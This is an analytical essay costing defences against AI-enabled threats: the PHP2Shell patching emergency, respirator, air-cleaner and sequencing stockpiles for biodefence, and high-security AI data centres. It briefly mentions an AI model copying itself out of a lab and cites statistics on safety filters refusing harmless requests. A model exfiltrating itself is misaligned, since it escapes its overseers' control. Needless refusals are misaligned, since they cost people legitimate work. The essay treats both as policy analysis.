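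On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP with OpenAI's models. Within two weeks, a Calif researcher had shown that an old flaw in PHP could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. Fixing it took another two months and required major changes to PHP's core, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). Another firm, Wiz, independently found a related flaw, and the two became known as PHP2Shell.

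The maintainers planned to release the patches on 22 October, but information about the flaws leaked first. According to Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, the flaws' reference numbers began circulating online on 20 October, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working. PHP moved the release up a day, to 21 October. That morning, the software supplier Chainguard published the fix more than six hours before the official release. By the time of that release, more than 100 internet addresses were already running scanning tools named after the flaw.

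For the companies that run websites, most of the work began at that point. OVHcloud, a French hosting company, had 5,000 servers carrying more than 6 million sites on 15 versions of PHP. OVHcloud's *php2shell* explains that the official fix was nearly 3,000 lines long and covered only recent versions, with a smaller stopgap for three older ones. OVHcloud's engineers had to write their own fix for the remaining eight. Automated tests missed two defects in that fix, which colleagues caught by reading the code. OVHcloud also added a filter to detect attacks before they reached a site, but at first used it only for monitoring, not blocking, because some legitimate upload forms looked the same as an attack.

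Webglobe, a smaller hosting company, updated the supported versions on its 1,200 servers in about three hours and spent all of the next day working on the oldest ones, according to Lupa.cz's *PHP2Shell očima CTO Webglobe*, a promotional article. Restarting services briefly took sites offline, and the servers that supplied some of the patches were overloaded.

Nobody has published a bill for all this, but the timeline is detailed enough for a rough one. The staffing figures below are invented.

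| Stage | Assumed work | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming | 3 researchers for two weeks | $24,000 |
| Writing and testing the official fix | 10 people for two months | $330,000 |
| Installing it on 1,200 servers | 10 engineers for 30 hours each | $30,000, or $25 per server |
| Installing it on 22.6 million servers | $25 per server | $565m |
| Installing it on 50 million servers | $25 per server | $1.25bn |

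One server count comes from the security firm Palo Alto Networks, as reported in Business Today's *What is PHP*, and the other from the internet-scanning firm Censys. They differ by more than a factor of two, but installation would still be most of the cost even if the errors were much larger. At only $2.50 per server, using the smaller count, installation would cost $56 million, or about 160 times the cost of finding the flaw and writing the fix, so a model that found such flaws for free would barely change the total.

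This suggests that the cheapest defence was more staff for PHP itself. Reuters' *PHP Foundation 'under-funded' with one full-time staff member, director says* reports that the foundation has one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors, while proposed code changes have nearly doubled in a year. Fifteen full-time engineers would cost about $3 million a year. If an emergency costs $565 million, they would pay for themselves by cutting the yearly chance of one by about half a percentage point. Websites would still have had to install a fix released in 2024, but it could have been part of a routine update. OpenAI responded to PHP2Shell by promising $1 billion of subsidised AI access for poorly funded defenders, according to IT之家's *影响约 70% 网站：PHP 高危漏洞被修复*. Access to models would help most with finding flaws, but the PHP project had already known about this one for two years.

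### Costs that no security budget records

Britain's cybersecurity agency advised anyone who couldn't install the patch to take their systems offline. TechRadar's *Which major websites have been hit by the PHP security crisis?* lists 32 UK government services that went offline, several BBC pages that were restricted or unavailable, and websites and apps that the telecoms company Orange suspended across dozens of countries. In the Netherlands, the disruption affected some hospital websites and DigiD, the login system for public services. BambooHR, which makes personnel software, warned customers that payroll might be late.

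Hardly any of the time that users lose to outages, or that volunteers spend on repairs, would appear as security spending. If a million people each lost half an hour because a login system was down, the loss would be about $10 million at the US health department's value of $20.27 for an hour of unpaid time. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Impact of PHP vulnerabilities on Wikimedia tools and services* (2026) explains that the foundation took many supporting services offline, and that some couldn't return until the volunteers who ran them, whom Wikimedia doesn't pay for this work, had made changes. PHP's team also worked through weekends and around the clock.

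Some of the work comes after patching. One of the flaws could expose passwords and access keys held in a server's memory, and a patch doesn't stop an attacker from using those already copied. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* recommends replacing the passwords and keys, but acknowledges that this is slow and breaks things because older programs often have passwords written into their code.

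Some experts now think the alarm was excessive. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that about three weeks after the patch, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. The attempts are weak evidence of danger, because many were only scans. Webglobe saw thousands of requests related to the flaw, but none matched the known method of attack. The small number of break-ins doesn't show that the shutdowns were unnecessary, since a successful defence would also have kept the number low. One intruder used the flaw to enter a US government-affiliated network, and other victims may not yet know that they were attacked.

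AI's share of the cost is easier to judge here than for cybercrime as a whole. The faulty code dates from at least 2012, and Wiz thought a human attacker would have found it extraordinarily complicated to exploit. Without AI, the flaw might have remained harmless for years, which would make nearly the whole cost of the emergency incremental. But defenders couldn't have avoided that cost by ignoring the flaw, because attackers were gaining access to similar models. According to Mint's *Why a PHP bug is a business risk*, Amazon detected an attempt to exploit it on 17 October, four days before the patch.

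The cost also recurs. On 19 November PHP released patches for 18 more flaws, seven of them critical, though these affect only unusual set-ups.

### Machines that nobody patches

RAND has argued that AI lowers the cost of removing each additional vulnerability enough to favour defenders. The argument fits Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which a program has a limited number of flaws. A defender who can remove each flaw cheaply keeps going until the few that remain cost an attacker more to find than they are worth.

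Murphy and Stone reply that this describes well-run technology companies. They call the rest "trailing-edge organisations", which run old software, employ few security staff and install patches late or never. In a government survey, only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. An official at ARPA-H, the US health research agency, put health care's average time to patch a vulnerability at 491 days, compared with 60 to 90 in other sectors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*.

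Murphy and Stone think this neglect may have been a reasonable bet, because skilled attackers were so scarce that most vulnerable firms never faced one. AI changes that bet by making attacks cheaper. It also shortens the time attackers need to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack.

The two changes hurt different organisations. Suppose attackers once needed 30 days to work out an attack from a published patch, and AI cuts that to two. A business that always patches within 14 days was safe from such attacks and is now exposed for up to 12 days. A hospital that takes 491 days was already exposed for 461 of them and is now exposed for 489, an increase of only 6%. The hospital suffers more from the fall in the cost of attacks than from the speed-up.

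Publishing a patch can make things worse for an organisation that doesn't install it, because attackers study the fix to find the flaw. If AI helps developers publish ten times as many patches, attackers get ten times as many clues to the flaws such an organisation hasn't fixed.

PHP2Shell strongly supports the trailing-edge argument. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026) reports that nearly 73% of PHP installations were running versions past the end of their support. Four weeks after the release, more than half of the 50 million exposed servers remained unpatched, according to Censys data in Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026). That share could be too high or too low. External scans often rely on version numbers, which proved unreliable, and a server with a home-made fix like OVHcloud's may still report an old version. But the error would have to be very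 large for those figures to be evidence of prompt patching.

RAND's argument is strongest where one company installs patches for everybody, as OVHcloud did without its customers having to do anything. At $25 per server, protecting its 6 million sites would cost about two cents per site, or 20 cents if the extra work on old versions multiplied the cost by ten. A dental practice with its own web server might pay a contractor $200 for two hours of work. Moving such firms onto shared services could therefore save more than giving them better tools for finding flaws, although a mistake by the host would then affect millions of sites at once.

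The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the near term, but sees long-term potential for defenders. How long the attackers' advantage lasts probably depends less on the models than on how quickly people replace old systems. OpenAI has suggested the more drastic remedy of constantly scanning the whole internet and either warning a site's owner or patching the machine directly. It has also asked whether governments and operators should exploit a flaw to repair their own systems when they have lost administrative access, according to Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026). Patching machines remotely in these ways would make fixes much cheaper to install, but someone would have to take responsibility for the sites it broke.

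### Replacing the code instead

Both PHP2Shell flaws are memory errors, which are common in C, the language used for most of PHP's core. At least seven of the 18 flaws patched in November were also memory errors, judging by the descriptions in Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026). Developers could prevent most such errors by rewriting the code in a memory-safe language such as Rust, which rejects many unsafe operations before a program runs. A stronger option is formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

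The best-documented figure for the work a proof takes comes from seL4, a small operating-system core that Gerwin Klein and colleagues verified in 2009. It had 8,700 lines of C, and the proof took about 20 person-years, of which about 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into tools and methods that others could reuse. For rewriting, the cost per line is a day's wages divided by the number of lines an engineer can finish in a day. The two rewriting speeds in the table are invented, and all four rows use a wage of $100 an hour.

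| Method | Cost per line | Cost for a million lines |
|---|---|---|
| AI drafts the new code and an engineer checks 500 lines a day | $1.60 | $1.6m |
| An engineer rewrites and tests 50 lines a day | $16 | $16m |
| Proof, counting only the work specific to seL4 | $253 | $253m |
| Proof, including tools and methods | $460 | $460m |

The proof costs for a million lines are probably underestimates if the work is done by hand, because each part of a large program can interact with many others. AI could greatly reduce these costs, since a computer can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. AI-drafted Rust is harder to trust, so the result in the first row depends on how well the engineer checks the code.

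Even a $460 million proof would cost less than the $565 million that a single emergency on the scale of PHP2Shell might cost. A society that expected several such emergencies would save money by paying for the proof, and a rewrite would save money if it prevented only a small fraction of the losses from one. But no single user has much reason to pay, because everyone else would benefit for free. Murphy and Stone cite a 2025 proposal by Bradley to convert memory-unsafe code automatically, and they accept that verification may be realistic for some well-equipped companies.

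Neither method removes every flaw. The November patches also fixed a request-smuggling flaw, which lets an attacker hide one web request inside another. A programmer can introduce that flaw in Rust as easily as in C. A proof covers only the properties in its specification. A new version would also have to reproduce old behaviour that websites rely on. OVHcloud kept the upload feature that PHP's temporary fix disabled because websites rely on it.

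Website owners would then have to install the new version. About 7.7% of PHP sites still run version 5, which lost support in 2018, and their owners have ignored several free upgrades. A realistic budget for rewriting PHP would include the cost of moving those sites to the new version or persuading their owners to close them.

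## What would it cost to protect people from AI-enabled biological attack?

A vaccine, the closest thing medicine has to a software patch, works against one disease or a few related ones and must be given to each person. Under its 2022 biodefence strategy, the US government aims to have a candidate vaccine within 100 days of recognising a serious new threat, and enough doses for everyone 30 days later. In the RAND study *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025) work out what equipment might keep the United States running for those 130 days.

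Most US biodefence money goes to medicines. Project BioShield, a federal fund, spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but the law restricts it to threats on an official list. In *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, Swett and Patel criticise the list as outdated. They also criticise the "one bug, one drug" approach, in which each new product can take years and cost billions of dollars.

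*The Four Pillars*, an essay on an online forum, makes the main argument against such lists: an attacker can choose a disease that isn't on them. AI widens that choice. But any pathogen has to enter the body, and the lungs are the hardest route to guard because nobody can stop breathing. To cause a catastrophe, a pathogen also has to spread, which leaves genetic traces that a laboratory can find. Respirators, clean air and genetic sequencing rely on these facts, so planners can estimate their cost without knowing which disease will come. That cost depends mainly on how many people need protection, because the same respirator works against one engineered disease or fifty. By contrast, doubling the number of missiles roughly doubled the price of Golden Dome's space layer.

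### Respirators and clean air

Patel and colleagues start with the people who run power stations, water supplies, food distribution and other essential services. They update a 2007 government estimate to put the number of these workers at about 16 million, and set the goal of keeping at least half of them healthy until a vaccine arrives.

In their "fast" scenario, an airborne disease kills everyone who catches it. Even under a strict lockdown, cases double every 3.43 days, the rate in China's Hubei province in early 2020. Starting from one case, half the essential workers would have the disease by day 79, long before the vaccine. The researchers aren't confident that such a disease is biologically possible, but they use it as a safety margin.

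Their calculation of how much protection a high-risk worker needs reduces to a simple rule:

*protection breathing in × protection breathing out × air changes per hour ≥ 100,000*

They choose the elastomeric half-mask respirator, a reusable rubber-like mask with replaceable filters. In tests, some models had an average protection factor of 200, meaning the wearer breathed in one particle for every 200 in the surrounding air. The researchers assume that a version without an exhalation valve filters outgoing breath equally well. Filtering both incoming and outgoing breath would then give a combined factor of 40,000 (200 × 200), which leaves air cleaners to provide 2.5 air changes an hour.

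If each worker has 100 square metres of floor under a 3-metre ceiling, the air cleaners have to treat 4.8 billion cubic metres of space. A cheap unit built from a household fan and filters cleans about 1,200 cubic metres an hour, so the country needs 10 million of them.

| Item | Quantity | Ready within one year | Ready in three to five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators | 16 million | $800m ($50 each) | $400m ($25 each) |
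| Air cleaners | 10 million | $1bn ($100 each) | $500m ($50 each) |
| Total | | $1.8bn | $900m |

The faster schedule costs twice as much because manufacturers would have to expand their factories in a hurry.

These totals depend heavily on how well the respirators fit, because the protection factor enters the rule twice, once for each direction. If workers achieved a factor of 100 instead of 200 each way, they would need 10 air changes an hour and 40 million air cleaners. That would add $1.5 billion at the lower price, nearly four times the cost of the respirators. US workplace regulators credit this type of respirator with a deliberately cautious factor of 10, at which the rule would require 4 billion air cleaners.

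An average can also hide bad leaks. Two infectious workers with factors of 390 and 10 average 200, but together they release about ten times as many particles as two workers at 200 each. Checking how well masks fit may therefore do more good than buying extra air cleaners.

Patel and colleagues assume a nearly worst-case disease but a nearly best-case response from society. The authorities recognise the threat at the first death, everyone except essential workers stays at home, and none of those workers stays away out of fear. If the lockdown cut a $30 trillion economy by a quarter, 130 days of it would cost about $2.7 trillion. That loss counts as damage rather than a defence cost, but an attack would still be expensive even with $900 million of equipment.

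The researchers describe their work as not "precise or conclusive", and they propose a useful test in which the military would supply some isolated bases with protective equipment and compare their rates of flu and other common infections with those at unprotected bases. If flu spread through the protected bases anyway, the equipment would also fail against something more contagious. Stopping flu would be weaker evidence that the equipment works, since flu spreads far more slowly than the imagined disease.

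### From a purchase price to a yearly cost

The $400 million pays for respirators but not for storing them or replacing parts that expire. Patel and colleagues give typical shelf lives of two to five years for filters and five to ten for facepieces. *The Four Pillars* puts a set of replacement filters at about $10. The table assumes that facepieces last eight years and filters four. The prices for storage, delivery and fit testing are invented.

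| Item | Calculation | Cost over eight years | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respirators | 16m × $25 | $400m | $50m |
| One new set of filters | 16m × $10 | $160m | $20m |
| Storage | 16m × $0.50 × 8 years | $64m | $8m |
| Delivery to workplaces | 16m × $5 | $80m | $10m |
| One fit test per worker | 16m × $20 | $320m | $40m |
| Total | | $1,024m | $128m |

The purchase price is only 39% of this total, which comes to $8 per worker per year. Each row below changes one assumption.

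| Change | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| None | $128m |
| Facepieces last 10 years and filters 5 | $104m |
| Facepieces last 5 years and filters 2 | $232m |
| Respirators cost $50 each | $178m |
| 12 million workers | $96m |
| 45 million workers | $360m |

*The Four Pillars* gives a range of 12 million to 45 million essential workers, and this range affects the total cost more than the price of a mask does. A government that wants to control the cost should first decide whether supermarket cashiers and lorry mechanics count as essential.

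The essay also suggests that the United States could stockpile 30 million respirators for less than $500 million. That is under $17 each, below the essay's price range of $20 to $80, so the estimate depends on a large bulk discount. Some overseas manufacturers advertise prices below $5.

The country already has some of this equipment. The health and homeland security departments bought about 2.7 million elastomeric respirators in 2023 and 2024, enough for 17% of the 16 million workers. The respirators count towards the RAND target only if they filter exhaled air.

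An outbreak would add the cost of replacement filters. Filters can last six months in clean air, but they may clog within 30 days in a dusty workplace. Four extra sets over 130 days would cost $40 per worker, more than the respirator.

Delivery is probably the least certain cost. The federal stockpile sends supplies to states that request them, and the states decide who gets them. *The Four Pillars* sets a target of getting respirators to workers within 24 hours, which would probably mean storing them at or near workplaces. Patel and colleagues suggest requiring health care facilities to hold 100 days of respiratory protection. That would speed up delivery but move part of the cost from taxpayers to hospitals.

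### Detecting an outbreak without symptoms

In the study's "silent" scenario, people spread a disease for months before they feel ill. HIV spread for at least two decades before doctors noticed an unusual cluster of illness in 1981. Cases of an airborne disease that behaved the same way could double every 1.6 days, because nobody would have a reason to stay at home. The disease could infect half the population by day 44, before anyone had started using the stored respirators.

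The proposed defence is metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for particular diseases. Software then looks for unfamiliar sequences that keep appearing. Patel and colleagues, who price two such systems, aim to raise the alarm before 1% of the population has caught the disease, about nine days before half would have it.

| | Nasal swabs | Aircraft wastewater |
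|---|---|---|
| Samples per day | 10,000 at $1 | 10 at $10, one per airport |
| Sequencing per day | 172 runs at $1,000 | 12 runs at $15,000 |
| Staff, preparation and data per day | $172,000 | $180,000 |
| Total per day | $354,000 | $360,000 |
| Total per year | $129m | $131m |

Nearly half of each total comes from the researchers' rule of thumb that staff, preparation and data cost as much as the sequencing.

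The quantities are also inconsistent. The prices are based on laboratories reading 515 million genetic fragments a day from swabs and 90 billion from wastewater. In the summary published in RAND's journal, Patel and colleagues recommend 16 million and 145 billion. At the same unit prices, these quantities would cost about $8 million a year for swabs and $208 million for wastewater. The combined cost would fall only from $260 million to $216 million, but the swab system would cost one-sixteenth as much.

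*The Four Pillars* gives a much lower estimate for a harder task, suggesting that an outbreak could be detected at 0.1% of the population for less than about $100 million a year. Detecting a disease at a tenth of the prevalence takes roughly ten times as much sequencing, which would cost around $2 billion a year at RAND's prices. Sequencing costs have fallen dramatically before, so a further 95% fall is conceivable, but planners can't rely on one for next year's budget.

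Neither estimate includes much for checking alarms, though confirming a threat, like confirming a software flaw, could cost far more than detecting it. The RAND researchers leave out the work of determining whether an unfamiliar sequence is dangerous, which would be difficult if nobody had symptoms. One day of mistaken lockdown would cost about $20 billion, again assuming a quarter of output is lost, which is enough to run both systems for nearly 80 years.

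### Protected spaces

The "saturating" scenario involves a microbe that grows outdoors and contaminates the air. Avoiding other people no longer helps, and most of the population has to shelter for at least a year. Patel and colleagues calculate that shelters and protective equipment together would have to reduce exposure by a factor of about 100 million, averaged over a worker's time indoors and outdoors.

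One proposal would shelter key personnel in a sealed warehouse with filtered air and an airlock. Tents inside would filter the air again so that people could eat and sleep without masks. Ordinary households would get a kit of sealing materials, a ventilation unit that fits a doorway, and a tent for one room. Workers who go outside would need fully sealed suits with their own air supply, because no filter mask is likely to be good enough.

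The study estimates the cost of only the initial research, at tens of millions of dollars. A rough calculation suggests that equipment on this scale would cost far more than everything in the other two scenarios. *The Four Pillars* puts suits with an air supply at $2,000 to $10,000 each, so giving one to every essential worker would cost $32 billion to $160 billion, though sharing suits would reduce that. For household kits, every $100 spent per person adds $34 billion.

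The essay proposes a cheaper approach: spending $5 million to $10 million a year to develop instructions for converting ordinary buildings into shelters with materials already on hand. The aim is to cut exposure by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000, which falls short of RAND's target by a factor of at least 1,000. That target depends on an outdoor concentration that the researchers call an extreme upper bound, so a weaker shelter might be enough for a milder case. The researchers also don't know whether large pressurised buildings leak, or how well two filters in a row work in practice. It makes sense to spend tens of millions of dollars answering these questions before committing tens of billions to shelters.

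### From parts to programmes

These parts can be compared with larger programmes by their annual cost. If the air cleaners last ten years, and storing, moving and maintaining them costs as much as buying them, their total cost is $100 million a year. Adding $128 million for respirators and $260 million for sequencing brings the total to about $490 million a year, or $1.44 per American.

| Programme | Cost | What it would buy |
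|---|---|---|
| Physical defences, mostly at RAND's prices | about $490m a year | Respirators, air cleaners and sequencing |
| Project BioShield (existing) | hundreds of millions a year | Mainly medicines for listed threats |
| Apollo Program for Biodefense | about $10bn a year | Fifteen technologies, from vaccines to cleaner buildings |
| Forum estimate for the European Union | about €19bn, then €1–2bn a year | Germ-killing lights in public places, and masks for part of the population |

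The $10 billion figure comes from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2021). The commission, a private panel led by former US politicians, predicted that the programme would end the era of pandemic threats by 2030. The programme would include prototype vaccines for all 25 virus families known to infect humans, drugs that work against several viruses, and factories that can switch quickly between products. The physical defences cost about a twentieth as much, at least partly because their scope is narrower.

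The commission's staff interviewed experts and held discussions but did no quantitative analysis, and the list of technologies doesn't include prices. The $10 billion figure is therefore a judgement about the scale of effort, and we can't use it to estimate what would be lost if Congress provided $5 billion instead.

The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) added AI as a sixteenth priority in July. The update calls for investment in disease surveillance, tools for tracing an attack to its source, safety tests of AI models, and better screening of DNA orders. It doesn't estimate the cost of any of these, and the $10 billion figure is a 2021 estimate for a smaller programme.

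*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, focuses more on sustained funding. The national wastewater network that the United States built during Covid-19 covers about 42% of the population and can give four to seven days' warning of a surge in a known disease. Emergency funds paid for it, and it has never had a permanent budget. The report proposes a trust fund that would support early warning for several years at a time.

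Stockpiles also need steady funding. If a government buys 16 million respirators and then refuses to pay for new filters in year four, its inventory will still list 16 million respirators, but few will be dependable. The $400 million purchase will have bought four years of protection instead of eight, doubling the yearly cost.

The European estimate is the weakest of the four. Its author calls some of the assumptions arbitrary and used a chatbot to estimate the €15 billion cost of the lights. The other €4.2 billion is meant to cover training, subsidised masks for 15% of the population and emergency stocks for another 15%, but at €60 per mask, the masks alone would cost about €8.1 billion. The estimate does show how scope affects price, since the lights would run every day in schools, shops and stations, whereas the RAND air cleaners would stay in storage until an emergency.

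The physical defences look affordable, since they would cost roughly as much as the US already spends on BioShield. The obstacle is partly legal. Swett and Patel say that the government's advanced research programmes don't cover respirators or air cleaning, and that BioShield can't pay for defences that aren't tied to a listed threat. They want Congress to remove that restriction. This could fund physical defences within the current total budget, but only by taking money from medicines.

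### How much of the bill belongs to AI?

Most of these defences would also help against a natural pandemic or a laboratory accident. An analyst who attributes their full cost to AI therefore overstates the cost of AI-related threats, and may also reject defences that are worth buying.

Natural pandemics alone probably justify the $490 million. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense puts the likely cost of Covid-19 to the United States at more than $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens once a century, the expected loss is $160 billion a year, and the defences would cover their cost by preventing 0.3% of it. They would also break even by preventing about 35 expected deaths a year, at the US health department's value of a statistical life. The Apollo Program would have to prevent about 6% of the loss to break even.

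Respirators for 16 million workers would not have protected most Americans from Covid-19, and many people would have refused to wear them. But 0.3% is a low threshold, and the commission expects such pandemics to occur more often than once a century.

A sceptic might still think the defences would do less than that against natural disease. The table shows how likely an AI-enabled attack would then have to be to justify the rest of the cost. It assumes that such an attack would also do $16 trillion of damage and that the defences would prevent a tenth of it, which is an invented figure.

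| Share of natural pandemic losses removed | Benefit against natural pandemics | Cost left for AI to justify | Break-even yearly chance of an AI-enabled attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $490m | 1 in 3,300 |
| 0.1% | $160m | $330m | 1 in 4,800 |
| 0.2% | $320m | $170m | 1 in 9,400 |
| 0.3% or more | at least $490m | $0 | Worth buying without AI |

Someone who puts the yearly chance of an AI-enabled attack at 1 in 5,000 would reject the programme if protection against such attacks had to justify its full cost. With the same equipment, price and threat from AI, they would accept it if the defences also prevented 0.2% of losses from natural pandemics.

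Incremental cost can be misleading because it changes abruptly. If the programme's benefits against natural pandemics are worth $480 million a year, a careful government won't buy it without the AI threat but may buy it with that threat, so the incremental cost is the full $490 million. If those benefits are worth $500 million, the government would buy the programme anyway, so the incremental cost is zero. The part of the programme's cost that exceeds those benefits is a better guide, because it falls only from $10 million to zero.

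On this evidence, the share of spending on respirators and air cleaners attributed to AI should be close to zero. The United States has bought few of them, but that is mostly a failure to prepare for natural disease. The same goes for testing aircraft wastewater, which is well suited to detecting natural outbreaks arriving from abroad. The swab system has a stronger link to deliberate attack, because it can detect a disease that someone releases inside the country. Even if all of its $129 million a year counted as a response to AI, it would be only about a quarter of the total.

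The shelters are different because Patel and colleagues found no clear historical precedent for the saturating scenario, so nearly all of the cost would be for engineered threats. Only part of that cost can be attributed to AI. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues warn against treating the risk before AI as zero, and cheaper laboratory tools also make attacks easier. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense cites trials in which people with modest scientific training produced much better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had an advanced AI model. Nobody has converted this improvement in plans into a yearly chance of attack. That probability would decide whether a shelter programme costing tens of billions of dollars was worth buying.

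## What does it cost to secure AI systems and keep them from causing harm?

Respirators and software patches limit the damage that someone can do with a capable AI model. The companies that build the models can act earlier, by stopping thieves from copying a model, refusing dangerous requests, or waiting before training the next one. Much of the cost of these measures is lost time and business, which rarely appear in a security budget.

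### What the highest level of security requires

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets, and level 3 criminal gangs and dishonest employees. Level 4 should stop ordinary operations by the most capable states, and Security Level 5 (SL5) should stop those states' top-priority operations.

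Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out draft requirements for that highest level in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They assume an attacker equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years, with up to $1 billion to spend and skills years ahead of anything public. The draft gives no prices, but it concentrates on work that companies must start years in advance, and much of the money would probably go to that work.

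Every computer that can reach the protected information must be in a room built to the US government's standard for handling intelligence secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, normally without windows. Computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, so the rooms need shielding. The racks that handle the weights need their own shielding, specified at 100 decibels, which cuts the power of a leaking signal by a factor of 10 billion.

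The chips may be harder to get than the building. They must block the host computer from reading their memory, encrypt the data they exchange, resist physical tampering and run only approved code. Nvidia's Blackwell chips don't fully meet these requirements, according to Thiergart and colleagues, partly because they rely on the host's processor for some of this protection. Chipmakers have to design these features in before manufacturing begins, so a company can't order suitable chips at short notice.

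Two people with the highest clearance must be in the secure area at all times, and everyone else needs an escort. Filling one post around the clock takes about five people, or $1 million a year at $200,000 each. Adding a second person around the clock at each of 100 posts would add $100 million a year. Vetting these people is harder, because private employers can't investigate staff as thoroughly as a government can. The draft leaves open whether private vetting could ever be good enough.

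The network has no connection to the outside world, and hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave that holds the weights. This works because the weights take up terabytes, far more than written answers do. If the company wants a thief to need at least a year to smuggle out one terabyte, data can leave at no more than 32 kilobytes a second, or about 5,000 English words a second. That may be enough for the company's own researchers, but a million customers each reading ten words a second would need nearly 2,000 times as much. The company could therefore use its best model for research inside the enclave but would struggle to sell access to it.

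Each enclave must also fit in a single facility, and larger transfers must travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out training one model across several distant sites. For a company that has already spread its chips across the country, that restriction could cost more than the shielding.

The speed limit would also slow a model that tried to copy itself outside, so some of the money spent to prevent theft also reduces the risk of losing control. An analyst who assigns the full cost to both threats counts it twice.

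### What "tens of billions" would buy

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, has proposed a national programme to make SL5 possible. The programme would cover hardware, software, staff, facilities and shared services such as quarterly staged attacks by US intelligence and military hackers. The government would own full-scale SL5 data centres and run them with private partners. IFP estimates that building them would take "tens of billions in funding".

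IFP doesn't break that figure down or say whether it includes the chips and power supply that any large AI data centre needs. These make up much of the cost. McKinsey, a consultancy, estimates that about 15% of AI infrastructure investment goes on land, materials and site development and 25% on power. Most of the rest buys chips and other computing equipment. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a year late also costs a 100-megawatt US data centre more than $500 million over its life, so a site ten times as large might lose about $5 billion.

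The table applies these figures to an imaginary one-gigawatt site that would cost $40 billion without special security. The surcharges and the six-month delay are invented.

| Part | Ordinary cost | Security surcharge | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | $6bn | 50% | $3.0bn |
| Power | $10bn | 10% | $1.0bn |
| Chips and other equipment | $24bn | 10% | $2.4bn |
| Opening six months late | – | – | $2.5bn |
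| Total | $40bn | | $8.9bn |

The secure site costs about $49 billion, of which only $8.9 billion is for security. IFP's figure looks more like the price of whole data centres than the extra cost of protecting them. If so, treating it as the extra cost of preventing theft could overstate that cost several times over.

Chip costs strongly affect the estimate because chips make up most of the investment. A 10% increase in equipment costs adds as much to the total as a 40% increase in building costs. A manufacturer would have to charge much more for a secure version of its hardware if it sold that version to a few buyers rather than to every customer, because it would have to recover the design cost from fewer sales.

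IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* explains that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later. The task force behind the SL5 draft wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Companies would pay for walls and chips early and postpone the working rules that slow research. But 2028 or 2029 may be too late for the draft's main purpose, protecting a company whose AI is close to doing AI research by itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, predict that AI will probably outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027.

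A smaller version could be ready sooner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes SL5 sites that run finished models but don't train them, and concludes that companies could build them today with proven technology. Their software is fixed, their connections are limited, and few people may enter, so RAND recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Some risk remains, since a thief can still copy a model from the ordinary data centre where the company trained it.

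### Knowledge that walks out of the door

A thief who can't copy a model's weights may still learn how the company trained it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, someone who stole a year's worth of these improvements could train an equally good model with about 35% of the computing. That would save around $650 million on a $1 billion training run, and the methods would help with later models too.

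These methods are in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The researchers identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain them. The experts they consulted rated human spying and careless staff as highly feasible routes for attackers at every level, from amateurs to top state agencies. Limiting the data that leaves the building would not stop an engineer from giving away a valuable idea in one sentence at a conference.

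The main defence is to divide the work so that few people know all of it. At the lower security levels, this is good practice that many companies may already follow. At the two highest levels, it may mean restricting where researchers can travel and whom they can talk to, which would make the company a very different place to work.

If a company had 1,000 researchers who each cost $1 million a year, and such rules slowed them by 10% (all invented figures), it would waste $100 million a year in pay. The lost time probably matters more, because a year's research would take about 40 days longer. A company might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its methods only at level 2, an example given by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

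### Filters against misuse

Developers run filters that check requests and answers for dangerous content, because protecting a model from theft does not stop customers from using it to get help with a weapon. The filters use computing power and sometimes block harmless requests.

Anthropic reported in early 2025 that its first full system of this kind added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model and increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026 it reported that a redesigned system added about 1% and had a refusal rate of 0.05%. The overhead fell mostly because the new system checks every exchange with a test that needs very little computing and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger filter.

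The table applies both sets of figures to a hypothetical developer that spends $10 billion a year running its models and receives a billion requests a day. Each refusal is assumed to waste two minutes, valued at $20.27 an hour, the US health department's figure for unpaid time.

| | First system | Redesigned system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing per year | $2.4bn | $100m |
| Refusals per day | 3.8 million | 500,000 |
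| Users' lost time per year | $940m | $120m |

The last row overstates the harm in one way, because the filters correctly refused some of those requests. It also doesn't show who is harmed. Someone asking for recipes will almost never notice the filter, while a virologist or a hospital's security tester may run into it every day. A refusal that delays a vaccine experiment or a software patch does far more harm than the loss of two minutes.

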